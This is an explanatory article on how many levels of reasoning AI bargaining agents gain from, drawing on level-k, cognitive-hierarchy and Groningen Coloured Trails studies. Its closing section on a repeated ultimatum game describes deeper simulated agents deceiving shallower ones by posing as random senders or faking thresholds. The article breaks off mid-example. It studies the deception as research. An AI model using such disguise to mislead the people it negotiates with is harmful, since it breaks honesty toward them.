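# How deeply AI agents should reason about each other when they bargain

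## Levels of reasoning about another agent, and what exploitation means

Depth of reasoning is the number of nested steps in which one agent models another agent that models it. An agent at depth zero acts on its own wishes and treats other agents as part of its surroundings. An agent at depth one predicts what a depth-zero agent will do and acts on that prediction. An agent at depth two predicts an agent at depth one, and the series can in principle continue indefinitely. Economists took up the idea in the 1990s to explain why people's play in experiments often departs from equilibrium predictions. Psychologists study the same capacity as part of theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and computer scientists build it into software that plays games or negotiates. For an AI agent that bargains on somebody's behalf, the depth is a design choice. Each step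 takes computation, and too few or too many steps can lead to a bad deal.

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain over one machine. The machine is worth either 9 or 5 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller's agent does not know which. The seller will sell for any price above 2. The buyer's agent makes an opening offer, the seller's agent names a final price, and the buyer's agent accepts or rejects it.

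A naive buyer's agent has no model of the seller. It opens at 6 when the machine is worth 9 to the buyer and at 3 when it is worth 5. A seller's agent one step deeper infers the value from the offer, so it names 8 after an opening of 6 and 4 after an opening of 3. The keen buyer, who values the machine at 9, gets a surplus of 1. If the keen buyer's agent expects that inference, it also opens at 3, gets the machine for 4 and keeps a surplus of 5, while the seller makes 2 instead of 6. A seller's agent one step deeper again knows that both kinds of buyer open at 3, so it learns nothing from the offer. Naming 4 would bring a certain profit of 2, but naming 8 brings a profit of 6 half the time, or 3 on average, so it names 8. The keen buyer's surplus falls back to 1, and the buyer who values the machine at 5 doesn't buy it, although a sale at 4 would have benefited both sides.

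Peter Dayan's *Mind Games*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, applies the same levels of reasoning to a shop with two goods. The buyer's first choice reveals its preferences to the seller, the seller then sets prices, and the buyer buys again. Buyers that reason more deeply partly hide their preferences, and sellers that reason more deeply ignore or reinterpret what the buyers show them. Dayan adds a buyer one level deeper, which plans around the seller's suspicion, and calls it the "cornered hacker".

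Each agent on the ladder plays a best response, the action with the highest payoff given what it believes the other will do. If that belief is wrong, the action may be a poor one. Haggling is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The two sides disagree about the price, but both lose when a worthwhile sale falls through. The ultimatum game is a simple version with two moves. A sender proposes how to split a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the proposal. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. In a single round, a receiver who cares only about money does best to accept any positive offer, and a sender who predicts this will offer very little. Over repeated rounds, rejecting an offer can earn the receiver more, because it may change what the sender offers next.

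### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

The level-k model puts the ladder into a formula for one-shot play, where nobody has a chance to learn. A level-0 player ignores the others and follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as

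a(k) = BR(a(k−1)),

where a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR gives the best response to an action. The whole sequence hangs on a(0), the anchor. Change what the unthinking player does, and the higher levels can move with it.

The standard example is the beauty contest game, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks about 15. The picks reach 0, the equilibrium, only after infinitely many steps of this reasoning.

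Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what the player believes. Their step-k player does not assume that everyone else stands exactly one step below. It holds a probability distribution over all the lower steps, in the proportions in which those players really occur:

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)],

where f(h) is the share of players who do h steps and g_k(h) is the share that a step-k player believes in. For f they use a Poisson distribution, which has one parameter, the mean number of steps. With a mean of 1.5, a step-2 player in the beauty contest reckons with 40% random players and 60% step-1 players. It expects an average of 40 and picks 27, against 22 for a level-2 player.

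As k grows, a cognitive-hierarchy player's beliefs approach the true distribution of steps. Players at steps k and k+1 end up with the same beliefs, choices and expected payoffs, so the gain from another step shrinks to zero. Under strict level-k, beliefs get worse with depth, since a level-7 player is certain that everybody else is at level 6. The harm from extra depth therefore depends heavily on whether the agent allows for opponents who reason less deeply.

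Camerer and colleagues found that means between 1 and 2 steps of reasoning fitted people's play in nearly 100 games, and they suggested 1.5 as a general-purpose value. This is a historical baseline for human play, mostly in games that gave players little chance to learn. But when groups of people repeat the beauty contest, their guesses drift towards 0. Zhang and Sarkar also found, in tests of up to ten levels, that language models can reason well beyond this baseline when told how deep their opponent reasons.

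### Why a shallow agent cannot model a deeper one

In software, the recursion has to stop somewhere. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, describes the usual procedure. Agent A predicts B's next action by simulating B's decision. This requires B's prediction of A, which in turn requires B's view of A's prediction of B, and so on. At a preset depth, the program uses a fixed guess, such as equal probabilities for all actions. It then works back up, computing the best response at each level. If A is unsure which of several models fits B, it has to simulate each one, and the number of branches multiplies with depth.

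The procedure assumes that each agent is deeper than the one it models. Two agents cannot both be right about this, and the shallower one cannot correct its mistake by ordinary inference. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to self-reference, because an agent that modelled a more sophisticated agent would have to model itself from outside its own hierarchy. In Bayesian updating, an agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about its opponent by how well that hypothesis predicted the opponent's last action, so a hypothesis missing from its list can never gain probability. A seller's agent whose list contains only naive buyers will mistake a disguised opening offer of 3 for the honest offer of a lukewarm buyer, and further offers of the same kind will make it more confident in that mistake.

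### Three ways of counting

Researchers number these steps differently, so a reader comparing papers can easily be off by one. Alon and colleagues use depth of mentalising (DoM), which extends the idea to repeated games and starts at −1. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij at the University of Groningen use zero-, first- and second-order theory of mind. Their simulations supply much of the evidence on how many levels benefit an agent.

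| What the agent does | In the haggling example | Level-k | DoM | Groningen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without a model of the other | Naive buyer | 0 | −1 | no counterpart |
| Predicts an agent of that kind | Seller who infers value from the offer | 1 | 0 | zero |
| Predicts the predictor | Buyer who disguises its value | 2 | 1 | first |
| Goes one step further | Sceptical seller | 3 | 2 | second |

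The rows match only roughly. In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij describe one step of iterated reasoning as only approximately the same as zero-order theory of mind. Their zero-order agent attributes no preferences to anyone. It estimates which actions others tend to choose, updates that estimate after every round, and responds to the most likely one. A DoM(0) agent infers the other agent's preferences from its actions, but does not assume that the other agent has beliefs about it. A level-1 player in a one-shot game learns nothing. The lowest levels also differ. A DoM(−1) sender in a repeated ultimatum game may raise its offer after a rejection, whereas a level-0 player in a single round has nothing to react to.

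A more important difference is that a Groningen agent can reason at any order up to its own, while a strict level-k player always reasons at exactly its own level. A Groningen agent of order k holds k+1 hypotheses about its opponent, checks which one predicts best, and can play as a lower-order agent when a simpler hypothesis predicts best. If a mismatch with the opponent would lose a strict level-k player money, the Groningen agent may need no more than a few rounds to learn and adjust.

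### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game that makes these steps very easy to see. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The natural starting point is 20, the largest certain sum. A level 1 player undercuts it by asking for 19, a level 2 player asks for 18, and a level 3 player asks for 17. Against an opponent who asks for 19, asking for 18 earns 38 (18 plus the bonus), asking for 17 earns only 17 because it misses the bonus, and asking for 20 without considering the opponent earns 20. Reasoning one level above the opponent therefore earns the most, while reasoning two levels above earns less than not thinking about the opponent at all. The player who asks for 17 here is overmentalising,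 which means attributing more strategic depth to the other player than that player has.

Taking the extra step and asking for 18 instead of the safe 20 gives up 2 certain shekels for a chance at the 20-shekel bonus, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the opponent asks for 19 exceeds 10%. The hardest request to beat is 19, which earns the bonus if the opponent asks for 20. If every opponent asks for either 19 or 20, and p is the probability of 19, then 18 is better than 19 when 18 + 20p exceeds 19 + 20(1 − p), which requires p above 52.5%.

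Of the 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who played this version, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. In equilibrium, half the players would have asked for 15 or 16, but only 7% did. Most of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice by level-k reasoning, and only one student described a fourth step. The cognitive-hierarchy model fitted to these choices gives a mean of 2.36 steps, somewhat above the usual 1.5.

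Against these opponents, the expected payoff is 23 shekels for asking 17, 22.4 for 16, 20.4 for 18, 16.2 for 15, and 20 for asking 20, which requires no reasoning about the opponent. The best depth is three steps, which leads a player to ask for 17 and is expected to earn 3 shekels more than no reasoning. Two steps further, the player asks for 15 and is expected to earn 3.8 shekels less than with no reasoning. The best depth depends on the opponents, so an agent cannot work it out from the rules of the game alone.

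In the 11–20 game, each depth from zero to nine has its own request, so an observer can at least guess the depth from the number (though many of the students who asked for 16 or less were guessing). In bargaining, different depths often lead to the same action. Zhang and Sarkar examine a negotiation in which two agents claim items from a common pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. Suppose the pool holds ten identical items and a level-0 agent claims six. Level 1 claims the remaining four. Level 2 best-responds to a claim of four by claiming six, as level 0 did. An agent that sees its counterparty (the agent on the other side of a negotiation) claim six therefore can't tell from the claim alone whether the counterparty is at level 0 or level 2.

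### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation means that one agent gains at another's expense by taking advantage of limits in the other's model or strategy. Outguessing another agent is not always exploitation, because it may not harm the other agent. In the 11–20 game, a player who undercuts the other wins 20 shekels from the experimenter, and the other player still gets everything it asked for.

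Judging whether one agent gains "at another's expense" requires a baseline. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the baseline can be the score a player can guarantee itself. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, point out that a player of rock-paper-scissors can guarantee itself an expected score of zero by choosing at random. If the player falls into a pattern instead, an opponent who spots it can push the score below zero. In bargaining, the guaranteed minimum is too low to be a useful baseline. The receiver in an ultimatum game can guarantee itself only 0, so by that standard a split of 99 to 1 does not come at its expense.

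It is more useful to compare what an agent got with what it would have got if its model of the counterparty had been correct. The seller who believes the disguised opening offer makes 2 but would have made 6 by recognising that the buyer was keen, so it was exploited by 4. By this test, a hard bargain need not be exploitation. A seller who names 8 because other buyers are waiting profits from a strong position, not from an error in the buyer's model.

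A better result for one side also doesn't show that it reasoned more deeply, because it may have had private information. Alon and colleagues use a zero-sum game in which chance selects one of two payoff tables and only the row player knows which. That player can have an advantage even if both reason equally well, so a fair test of depth has to keep the information fixed and vary only the depth. The haggling example does this on the buyer's side, where the naive buyer's agent knows the machine's value as well as the deeper one does but pays twice as much.

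General capability is harder to separate from depth of reasoning. A stronger language model may get better terms from a weaker one without modelling it any more deeply, because it calculates more reliably, keeps track of a longer exchange or words its offers more persuasively. It could also produce the right move from memory. Zhang and Sarkar altered the payoffs of the standard games because decades of published results on them have probably entered the training data. They also check separately whether an action suits the opponent's actual depth and whether it is the best response to the model's own stated belief. If a model fails the first check but passes the second, this suggests a wrong belief about the opponent rather than poor calculation.

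In simulations, the programmer can change only an agent's depth of reasoning, so a resulting difference in payoff can be attributed to depth, at least within the rules the programmer wrote. But two language models from different developers, or two generations from the same developer, usually differ in depth, skill and knowledge all at once.

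## Agents trading chips on a board: how many levels pay

Coloured Trails is a board game that Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and their colleagues developed to study how people and software agents make decisions together. The Groningen group uses a two-player version to model bargaining over several issues at once. Neither player knows at the start what the other wants, and they can exchange offers until they agree or give up, so the game is closer to a real negotiation than the 11–20 game is.

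The board is a square of 25 tiles in up to five colours. Both players start on the centre tile, and each holds four chips in a random mix of the same colours. To step onto a neighbouring tile, a player hands in a chip of that tile's colour. Each player also has a goal tile, chosen at random from the 12 tiles at least three steps from the centre. The players can see the board and each other's chips, but each knows only its own goal.

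A player scores 500 points for reaching the goal, or loses 100 points for every step short of it. Each unused chip is worth 50 points. The players take turns proposing a new division of the eight chips. The other player can accept, make a counteroffer, or withdraw, in which case both keep their original chips. Each player loses one point per round. A good trade can take both players to their goals, but they also compete for the spare chips.

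### How each agent chooses an offer

*Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) gives an example in which agent A holds three grey chips and a black one, and agent B holds three white chips and a grey one. A can take two steps towards its goal but needs a white chip for the third. B opens by offering its grey chip for A's black one, a trade that would leave A worse off.

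If A is a zero-order agent, it values each possible counteroffer O by

EV(O) = b(O) × π(O) + [1 − b(O)] × π(D₀),

where b(O) is its estimate of the chance that B accepts, π(O) is its own score if B does, and π(D₀) is its score with the original chips. Here π(D₀) is 0, leaving aside the small cost of each round. Giving two grey chips for one white chip would bring A's score to 500, and giving one grey chip for two white ones would bring it to 600. A therefore makes the greedier offer only if it thinks that the chance of acceptance is more than five sixths of the chance for the modest one.

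The estimates b(O) come entirely from experience. In its first game a zero-order agent asks for all eight chips, and it soon learns that this never works. When B refuses an offer, A lowers its estimate for that offer and for any offer that would give B even fewer chips. A also learns from B's own offers. B has just proposed to hold three white chips and a black one, so A concludes that B will probably not settle for less and that A is unlikely to get the white chip it needs. The learning speed, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation shifts these estimates. At 0 the agent keeps repeating the same offer, and at 1 it assumes that an offer B has refused once will fail for the rest of the game.

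If A is a first-order agent, it tries to infer B's goal from B's offer. For each of the 12 possible goal tiles, A calculates what B would gain from the trade. It rules out the tiles for which B would gain nothing and discounts those for which B would gain only 50 points, because in B's place it would have offered something else. Three tiles remain. For two of them, both agents could reach their goals if B ended up with a grey, a black and a white chip and A with two white chips and a grey one. For the third, B would need two white and two grey chips, and A would need to keep its black one. A now knows that a good deal exists but not which deal it is.

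To choose an offer, the first-order agent A predicts whether B will accept, withdraw or make a particular counteroffer. An offer that B is likely to refuse can still be worth making if the refusal leads to a counteroffer that A would accept. When B makes a counteroffer, A uses it to narrow down B's goal further. A assumes that B learns as fast as A does, and doesn't estimate B's actual learning speed.

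A second-order agent also considers that its partner may be inferring its goal from its offers. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015; in print 2017) compares two offers that such an agent could make. One would let a first-order partner rule out five of the 12 possible goals, and the other only two. The agent can make the more informative offer, expecting a refusal, and benefit from a counteroffer that takes its interests into account. It can also make an offer that misleads its partner.

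Working out what a partner wants takes first-order theory of mind in this game because the goals are private. The first-order agent is like the seller in the haggling example who infers the buyer's value, and the second-order agent is like the buyer who controls what its opening offer reveals. The Groningen orders for this game are therefore one higher than the orders in the previous section's rough table.

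### Little gain from one level, a large gain from two

In their 2013 simulations, de Weerd and colleagues paired agents of orders zero, one and two in every combination. They ran 1,000 games for each pair and varied both agents' learning speeds. They left out games in which a player could reach its goal without trading. If two agents hadn't agreed after 100 rounds, the negotiation failed and each lost 100 points.

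Two zero-order agents trade surprisingly well under good conditions. However, each can do better by learning more slowly, since an agent that hardly reacts to refusals behaves as if unwilling to concede. If both stop learning, they repeat incompatible offers until the negotiation fails.

Replacing one of them with a first-order agent prevents this failure, but the partner gets most of the benefit. The first-order agent adjusts its offers to what its partner wants, so a zero-order partner does best by barely learning and waiting for better terms. A first-order agent that makes the opening offer outscores a zero-order agent in the same position when both sides learn fast, but it does poorly when it learns slowly. At a learning speed of zero, it withdraws before making any offer, because it assumes that its partner won't adjust either and would accept only exactly what the partner wants, which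 the agent doesn't yet know.

Two first-order agents earn the highest joint surplus when both learn at full speed. But the slower learner usually scores better, so both have a reason to slow down, at least until their learning speed reaches about 0.2. Slowing down shrinks the surplus, but the negotiation doesn't collapse the way it can between zero-order agents.

A second-order agent gains more than its first-order partner, whatever their learning speeds. Their joint surplus depends mainly on how fast the first-order agent learns, and the speed that is best for that agent is also best for the pair. Two second-order agents have the highest individual gains and joint surplus when both learn slowly but not at zero speed. The gain from second-order reasoning therefore comes from both a larger joint surplus and a larger share of it. De Weerd and colleagues plot the scores for all pairs of learning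 speeds but give no single figure for how much of the gain comes from each source.

They explain the difference with a distinction from negotiation theory. In positional bargaining, the parties discuss only specific offers. In interest-based bargaining, they find out why each side wants what it asks for, which can reveal trades that benefit both. A zero-order agent can only bargain over positions. A first-order agent can discover its partner's interests, but only a second-order agent can deliberately communicate its own.

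In the longer study, De Weerd and colleagues tested this in a model where agents also learn from one game to the next. They expected agents with each order of theory of mind to outscore those one order below, and the joint surplus to rise as either agent reasoned more deeply. They again found that first-order theory of mind had limited effect, while second-order helped greatly because it let agents reason about how they communicate their interests.

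Results from an earlier one-shot version of the game support this explanation. De Weerd and colleagues report that first-order theory of mind was very useful in that version, but second-order theory of mind helped only when more than two players took part. With two players and no counteroffers, an agent gains nothing by telling its partner what it wants, because the partner never makes an offer in return. An AI agent that faces take-it-or-leave-it prices may therefore not need to reason as deeply about the other side as one that haggles.

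In the alternating-offers model, each additional order also lets an agent plan one more round ahead. A second-order agent therefore has both a deeper model of its partner and a longer planning horizon than a first-order agent. The simulations don't separate the two, so some of the gain may come from planning alone.

### When simple learning is enough

The zero-order agent in these studies is a stronger baseline than a level-0 player because it keeps learning. If its partner reasons more deeply, it may learn to behave as if it did too. De Weerd and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Pynadath and colleagues in which agents in a simple open-ended negotiation gained only marginally from theory of mind. A long exchange gives an agent more behaviour to learn from, so it has less need to reason about its partner's thinking.

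For this reason, the longer study uses a new board for every game, out of 5²⁴ (about 60 quadrillion) possible ones, so an agent can't simply remember which trade worked last time. In a 2022 study, the Groningen group varied how predictable the environment was and found that this affects how much agents gain from higher-order theory of mind. Their earlier work on competitive games is consistent with this. De Weerd and colleagues found that in rock-paper-scissors, remembering an opponent's past behaviour seemed to help an agent more than representing the opponent's mental states, but in a more complex bidding game, theory of mind gave a benefit that memory could not.

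If a purchasing agent orders the same part from the same supplier every week, its record of which prices the supplier accepted may be nearly as useful as a model of the supplier's reasoning. If it negotiates a different contract each time, that record is less useful, and the agent will likely benefit more from modeling the supplier's interests.

### People against the same agents

In *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge, 2015), 27 students at the University of Groningen each played 24 games of Coloured Trails against software. They played eight games each against zero-, first- and second-order agents, in random order, and did not know that the agents differed in depth of reasoning. A game ended after six refused offers, and students had 60 seconds for each decision. A third-order program then compared the students' offers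 with those that agents of each of the three orders would have made.

The students' offers resembled second-order play significantly more when their partner was a second-order agent. Their resemblance to zero- and first-order play didn't change significantly with the partner. Deals with second-order agents also tended to be more efficient, leaving less room to make one player better off without hurting the other. Deals with first-order agents were typically the least efficient. Neither the students nor the software systematically exploited the other.

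The second-order agents also opened differently, with offers that were meant to show what the agent wanted and were usually less generous than those of lower-order agents. Students scored higher against second-order agents when the students made the first offer. The lower-order agents opened with offers they expected the student to accept, and on average both players gained 15 points more when the agent opened than when the student did. (In this version the goal was worth 50 points and a spare chip 5.)

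These results suggest that when one side reasons more deeply, it can lead the other to play in a more sophisticated way. But the researchers chose games in which simulations predicted different outcomes for different orders, so depth probably mattered more in this experiment than it would in a random set of trades. An offer that looks like second-order play also doesn't prove that the student reasoned that way, since some students may have just responded well to a partner whose offers were more informative.

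### Why a third level adds so little

The evidence for diminishing returns comes mainly from work by de Weerd and colleagues on four zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, they ran 500 runs of 20 games for each pair of learning speeds, usually matching an agent with an opponent one order lower. First- and second-order agents clearly beat these lower-order opponents. A third-order agent beat a second-order opponent only narrowly, and sometimes lost to one that learned slowly. When a fourth-order agent played a third-order agent, the faster learner won.

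Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, which leaves little room for different predictions, so the researchers also tried a version with five. Returns still fell after the second level. In Limited Bidding, the more complex game mentioned above, each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5. Both players play one token per round, and the higher token wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, a third-order agent's average score against a second-order opponent exceeded 0.1 only if the opponent didn't learn at all. A fourth level brought no advantage.

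The third-order agent has the deeper model, but its opponent keeps changing strategy before it can make much use of it. Both agents start with zero-order play and move up as their predictions succeed. Once the third-order agent begins to play like a second-order agent, its second-order opponent has no hypothesis that fits. The opponent's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence in them and drifts back to zero-order play. The third-order agent then tries to take advantage by playing like a first-order agent. The opponent can recognise that behaviour, so it regains confidence in its predictions and changes its play again.

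This suggests that the limit comes from adaptive opponents, not depth itself. De Weerd and colleagues cite two other simulations that fit this interpretation. Franke and Galeazzi used level-k agents in randomly generated one-shot games and found that each level kept its advantage over the one below. Strict level-k agents never switch strategies, so a deeper agent's model of an opponent one level down stays correct. Devaine and colleagues let populations of agents evolve. In a competitive game of hide-and-seek, only the deepest agents survived. In a coordination game where the players preferred different outcomes, the population settled at two thirds second-order and one third first-order agents.

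The case for stopping at two levels is weaker for bargaining than it may seem from these numbers. De Weerd and colleagues found no further advantage beyond second order in one-shot Coloured Trails, but in their 2013 study of alternating offers they didn't test a third order and left the question to later research. A third level would still plausibly add less, because a second-order agent can already read its partner's interests and communicate its own. The third level would mainly help it discount offers designed to mislead it, so its value depends on how many partners the agent meets who make such offers.

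### Should depth stop at exactly two?

Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, argue that it should, at least in the mobile networks they study. In their setting, language-model agents manage parts of a network and send each other reports. An agent may misread accurate measurements and pass on a wrong conclusion, so the receiver has to decide how far to trust it. They choose the depth d that maximises

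V(d) − ℓ C(d),

where V(d) is the benefit of reasoning to depth d, C(d) is its computing cost, and ℓ sets how heavily that cost counts when decisions have to be fast.

The formula alone doesn't give an answer of two levels. The argument for two also relies on two claims. The first is that a receiver needs a second level to work out what a peer should have reported, so that it can judge what the peer did report. The second is that a third level is too uncertain to be useful. Each nested estimate is derived from the one before, so it can't contain more information about the original state and usually contains less. According to the argument, network measurements can still correct errors at level 2, but no measurement reveals the beliefs involved at level 3.

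One test of this used a simulated network cell with five small language models. During a surge of connection requests, four of the models wrongly concluded that the cell was idle, and one of those four had to decide which models to believe.

| Depth | Computing time per message | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 ms | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 ms | 5% |
| 2 | 1.52 ms | 100% |
| 3 | 2.57 ms | 8% |

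In this test, going from depth 2 to depth 3 lowers accuracy from 100% to 8%. It adds about one millisecond of computing time, roughly as much as going from depth 1 to depth 2, but depth 2 would be the better choice even if depth 3 took no extra time. The test covers only one scenario, in which most of the agents make the same mistake.

Weighing benefit against cost still applies to bargaining. If another level of reasoning costs a dollar in computing, it is worth adding for a contract where it improves the expected price by 50 dollars, but not for a purchase where the improvement is 20 cents. The benefit also depends on the opponents, as it did in the 11–20 game. The formula can therefore give different depths for different deals and opponents.

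The claim that one level is not enough also holds in Coloured Trails, but for a different reason. There the second level helps because an agent's offers change what its partner believes. Chergui and colleagues need the second level to predict what a peer with certain measurements should have reported, which is close to what a first-order agent in Coloured Trails does when it asks what it would have offered in its partner's place. Their level 3 concerns what the peer believes about the receiver's beliefs, which is roughly what a second-order agent models in Coloured Trails. Their limit of two therefore can't be carried over by matching the numbers. If the levels are matched by what they model, the limit could rule out second-order reasoning, which brought the largest gain in Coloured Trails.

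Their argument against a third level applies only partly to bargaining. Errors do accumulate in nested models of a partner, but each counteroffer gives the agent new evidence about what its partner inferred from the last offer, so the information doesn't have to decline steadily with depth. Even at the first level, a bargaining agent can't directly measure its partner's private goal, but its model can be useful without that measurement. The Groningen agents test their models against their partner's next move, and de Weerd and colleagues note that the agents gain from theory of mind even though their picture of the partner's beliefs is typically wrong.

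Another difference is that a bargaining partner may want to mislead. Chergui and colleagues acknowledge this problem elsewhere in their paper, using a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel on messages that people can send without penalty and nobody can verify. The more the interests of sender and receiver differ, the less precise a message must be for the receiver to believe it, and eventually the receiver can believe none. Offers in Coloured Trails are more credible than such messages because the partner can accept them, so an agent that hides its goal by asking for chips it doesn't need may end up with those chips.

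An agent that adds one level at a time and stops when the next level's benefit doesn't justify the extra reasoning could stop too early. In the alternating-offers game, going from zero to first order brings little benefit and can even lower the agent's score, while going on to second order brings a large gain. A developer would have to test both levels before deciding that deeper reasoning isn't worthwhile.

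## The repeated ultimatum game: how a deeper agent deceives a shallower one

In Coloured Trails, agents that could control what their offers revealed often chose to show a partner what they wanted, because a good trade helped both. Two agents that only have to divide a sum of money have much less reason to do this. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated agents of different depths in a repeated ultimatum game. The deeper agents deceived the shallower ones without being programmed to do so, while pursuing only their own payoffs.

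### The rules and the simplest senders

The game lasts 12 rounds. In every round the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share a. If the receiver accepts, the payoffs are

sender: 1 − a − η_S

receiver: a − η_R

and if it rejects, both payoffs are zero. The thresholds η_S and η_R are the smallest amounts that the sender and the receiver are willing to take. The sender's threshold is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the receiver's is either 0 or 0.35. A receiver with a threshold of 0.35 gains 0.05 by accepting an offer of 0.4 but loses 0.05 by accepting 0.3. Except for the random sender described below, each agent tries to earn as much as it can, and the deeper ones plan over the whole game, counting each round at 99% of the one before.

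The simplest senders, at DoM(−1), come in two kinds. The random sender draws each offer from the whole range with equal probability and takes no notice of the replies. The threshold sender keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on its offers, which start at 0 and 1, and nearly always picks the cheapest offer between them. If r is 1 after an acceptance and 0 after a rejection, the bounds change as follows:

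L_t = r·L_{t−1} + (1 − r)·a_{t−1}

U_t = (1 − r)·U_{t−1} + r·a_{t−1}

A rejection raises the lower bound to the rejected offer, and an acceptance lowers the upper bound to the accepted one. Alon and colleagues describe a sender that raises its offer after each rejection until the receiver accepts or the sender's own threshold rules out a higher offer, although the formula, read literally, would also let it repeat the rejected offer. Since the upper bound never rises, a receiver that accepts 0.1 in the first round can't get more than 0.1 from this sender later.

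### The interactive POMDP

Alon and colleagues use the interactive POMDP, a framework Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi published in 2005, to work out what the deeper agents do. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the full state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, revises these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff over the rest of the task.

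The interactive version adds the other agent to the list of unknowns. The other agent's "type" combines what it wants and can do with what it believes. Its beliefs may be about the first agent's type, which also includes beliefs. Each level therefore contains a full model of the level below it, down to DoM(−1).

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, a presentation of the ℵ-IPOMDP framework mentioned earlier, set out how such an agent updates its beliefs. Leaving out the agent's own actions to keep the formula short, the update is

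b_t(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ P(a | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(θ′ | θ, s, a) · b_{t−1}(s, θ).

Here s is the state of the world, θ is the other agent's type, a is the action it has just taken, and the sum runs over all earlier combinations of s and θ. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The first factor is the probability that an agent of type θ would have taken action a. The second allows for changes in the world, and the third for changes in the other agent's beliefs. The last is the old belief.

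The ultimatum game has no hidden state of the world, so only the other player's type remains uncertain and the update shrinks to

b_t(θ) ∝ P(a_t | θ, h_{t−1}) · b_{t−1}(θ),

where h is the history of offers and replies. A DoM(0) receiver considers three types of sender: random, threshold 0.1 and threshold 0.5. It starts with equal probabilities. A DoM(1) sender has to consider both the receiver's threshold and the receiver's beliefs about the sender. It can calculate those beliefs exactly, because both players know the starting probabilities and see every move.

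For each action, an agent adds the immediate payoff to the discounted value of playing well afterwards. This total is the action's Q-value, and the agent picks the action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T). The temperature T sets how random the choices are. Alon and colleagues mostly use T = 0.01, so an agent almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### How each level outwits the one below

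Each combination of types was run 20 times. When a DoM(0) receiver meets a DoM(−1) sender, it can usually identify the sender's type from the first offer, because a threshold sender opens at zero and a random sender usually doesn't. If the receiver concludes that it faces a threshold sender, it keeps rejecting offers so that the sender raises them. A receiver with a threshold of 0 accepts at 0.5, while one with a threshold of 0.35 holds out for more. If the receiver concludes that the sender is random, it accepts anything above its own threshold, since rejecting an offer has no effect on the next one.

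The DoM(1) sender can simulate this reasoning in full. The receiver's rejections cost the sender money, and the receiver stops rejecting offers only when it believes it can't influence the sender. The DoM(1) sender therefore imitates a random sender. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make. Once the receiver takes it for random, the sender cuts its offer to the lowest amount the receiver will accept and stays there.

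A random sender is as likely to make the same low offer eleven times in a row as to make any other particular sequence of eleven offers. The receiver compares only how probable the offers are under each type of sender, so it never treats the repetition itself as evidence against a random sender, though a person would probably find it odd.

A DoM(2) receiver knows that random-looking offers may come from a DoM(1) sender, and it deceives the sender in turn. If its threshold is 0, it rejects low offers as if its threshold were 0.35. The DoM(1) sender can only interpret these rejections as the behaviour of a DoM(0) receiver, so it concludes that the threshold really is high. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 then improves its offers, while a sender with a threshold of 0.1 changes little because its offers were already more generous.

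Alon and colleagues conclude that the ratio of total rewards always favours the deeper agent. This holds only weakly for the DoM(2) receiver, which earns more than a DoM(0) receiver would in its place but still gets less than the sender, because the sender never has to offer more than 0.4. This limit is probably partly because the sender considers only two kinds of receiver, with thresholds of 0 and 0.35, so the DoM(2) receiver has no type with a higher threshold to imitate.

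### A worked example

The following run is an illustration, not a result from the simulations. Offers move in steps of 0.1, the sender's threshold is 0.5, the receiver's is 0, and later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

Suppose first that a DoM(0) receiver faces a threshold sender, which opens with 0. A random sender would make this offer 1 time in 11, while a threshold sender makes it almost every time, so the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is random falls from 33% to about 4%. The receiver rejects offers of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and accepts 0.5 in round 6. By then it still can't tell whether the sender's threshold is 0.1 or 0.5, since both kinds have behaved alike. It accepts because taking 0.5 for seven rounds earns 3.5, whereas holding out for 0.6 would earn 3.6 if the threshold is 0.1 but only 3.0 if it is 0.5, or 3.3 on average.

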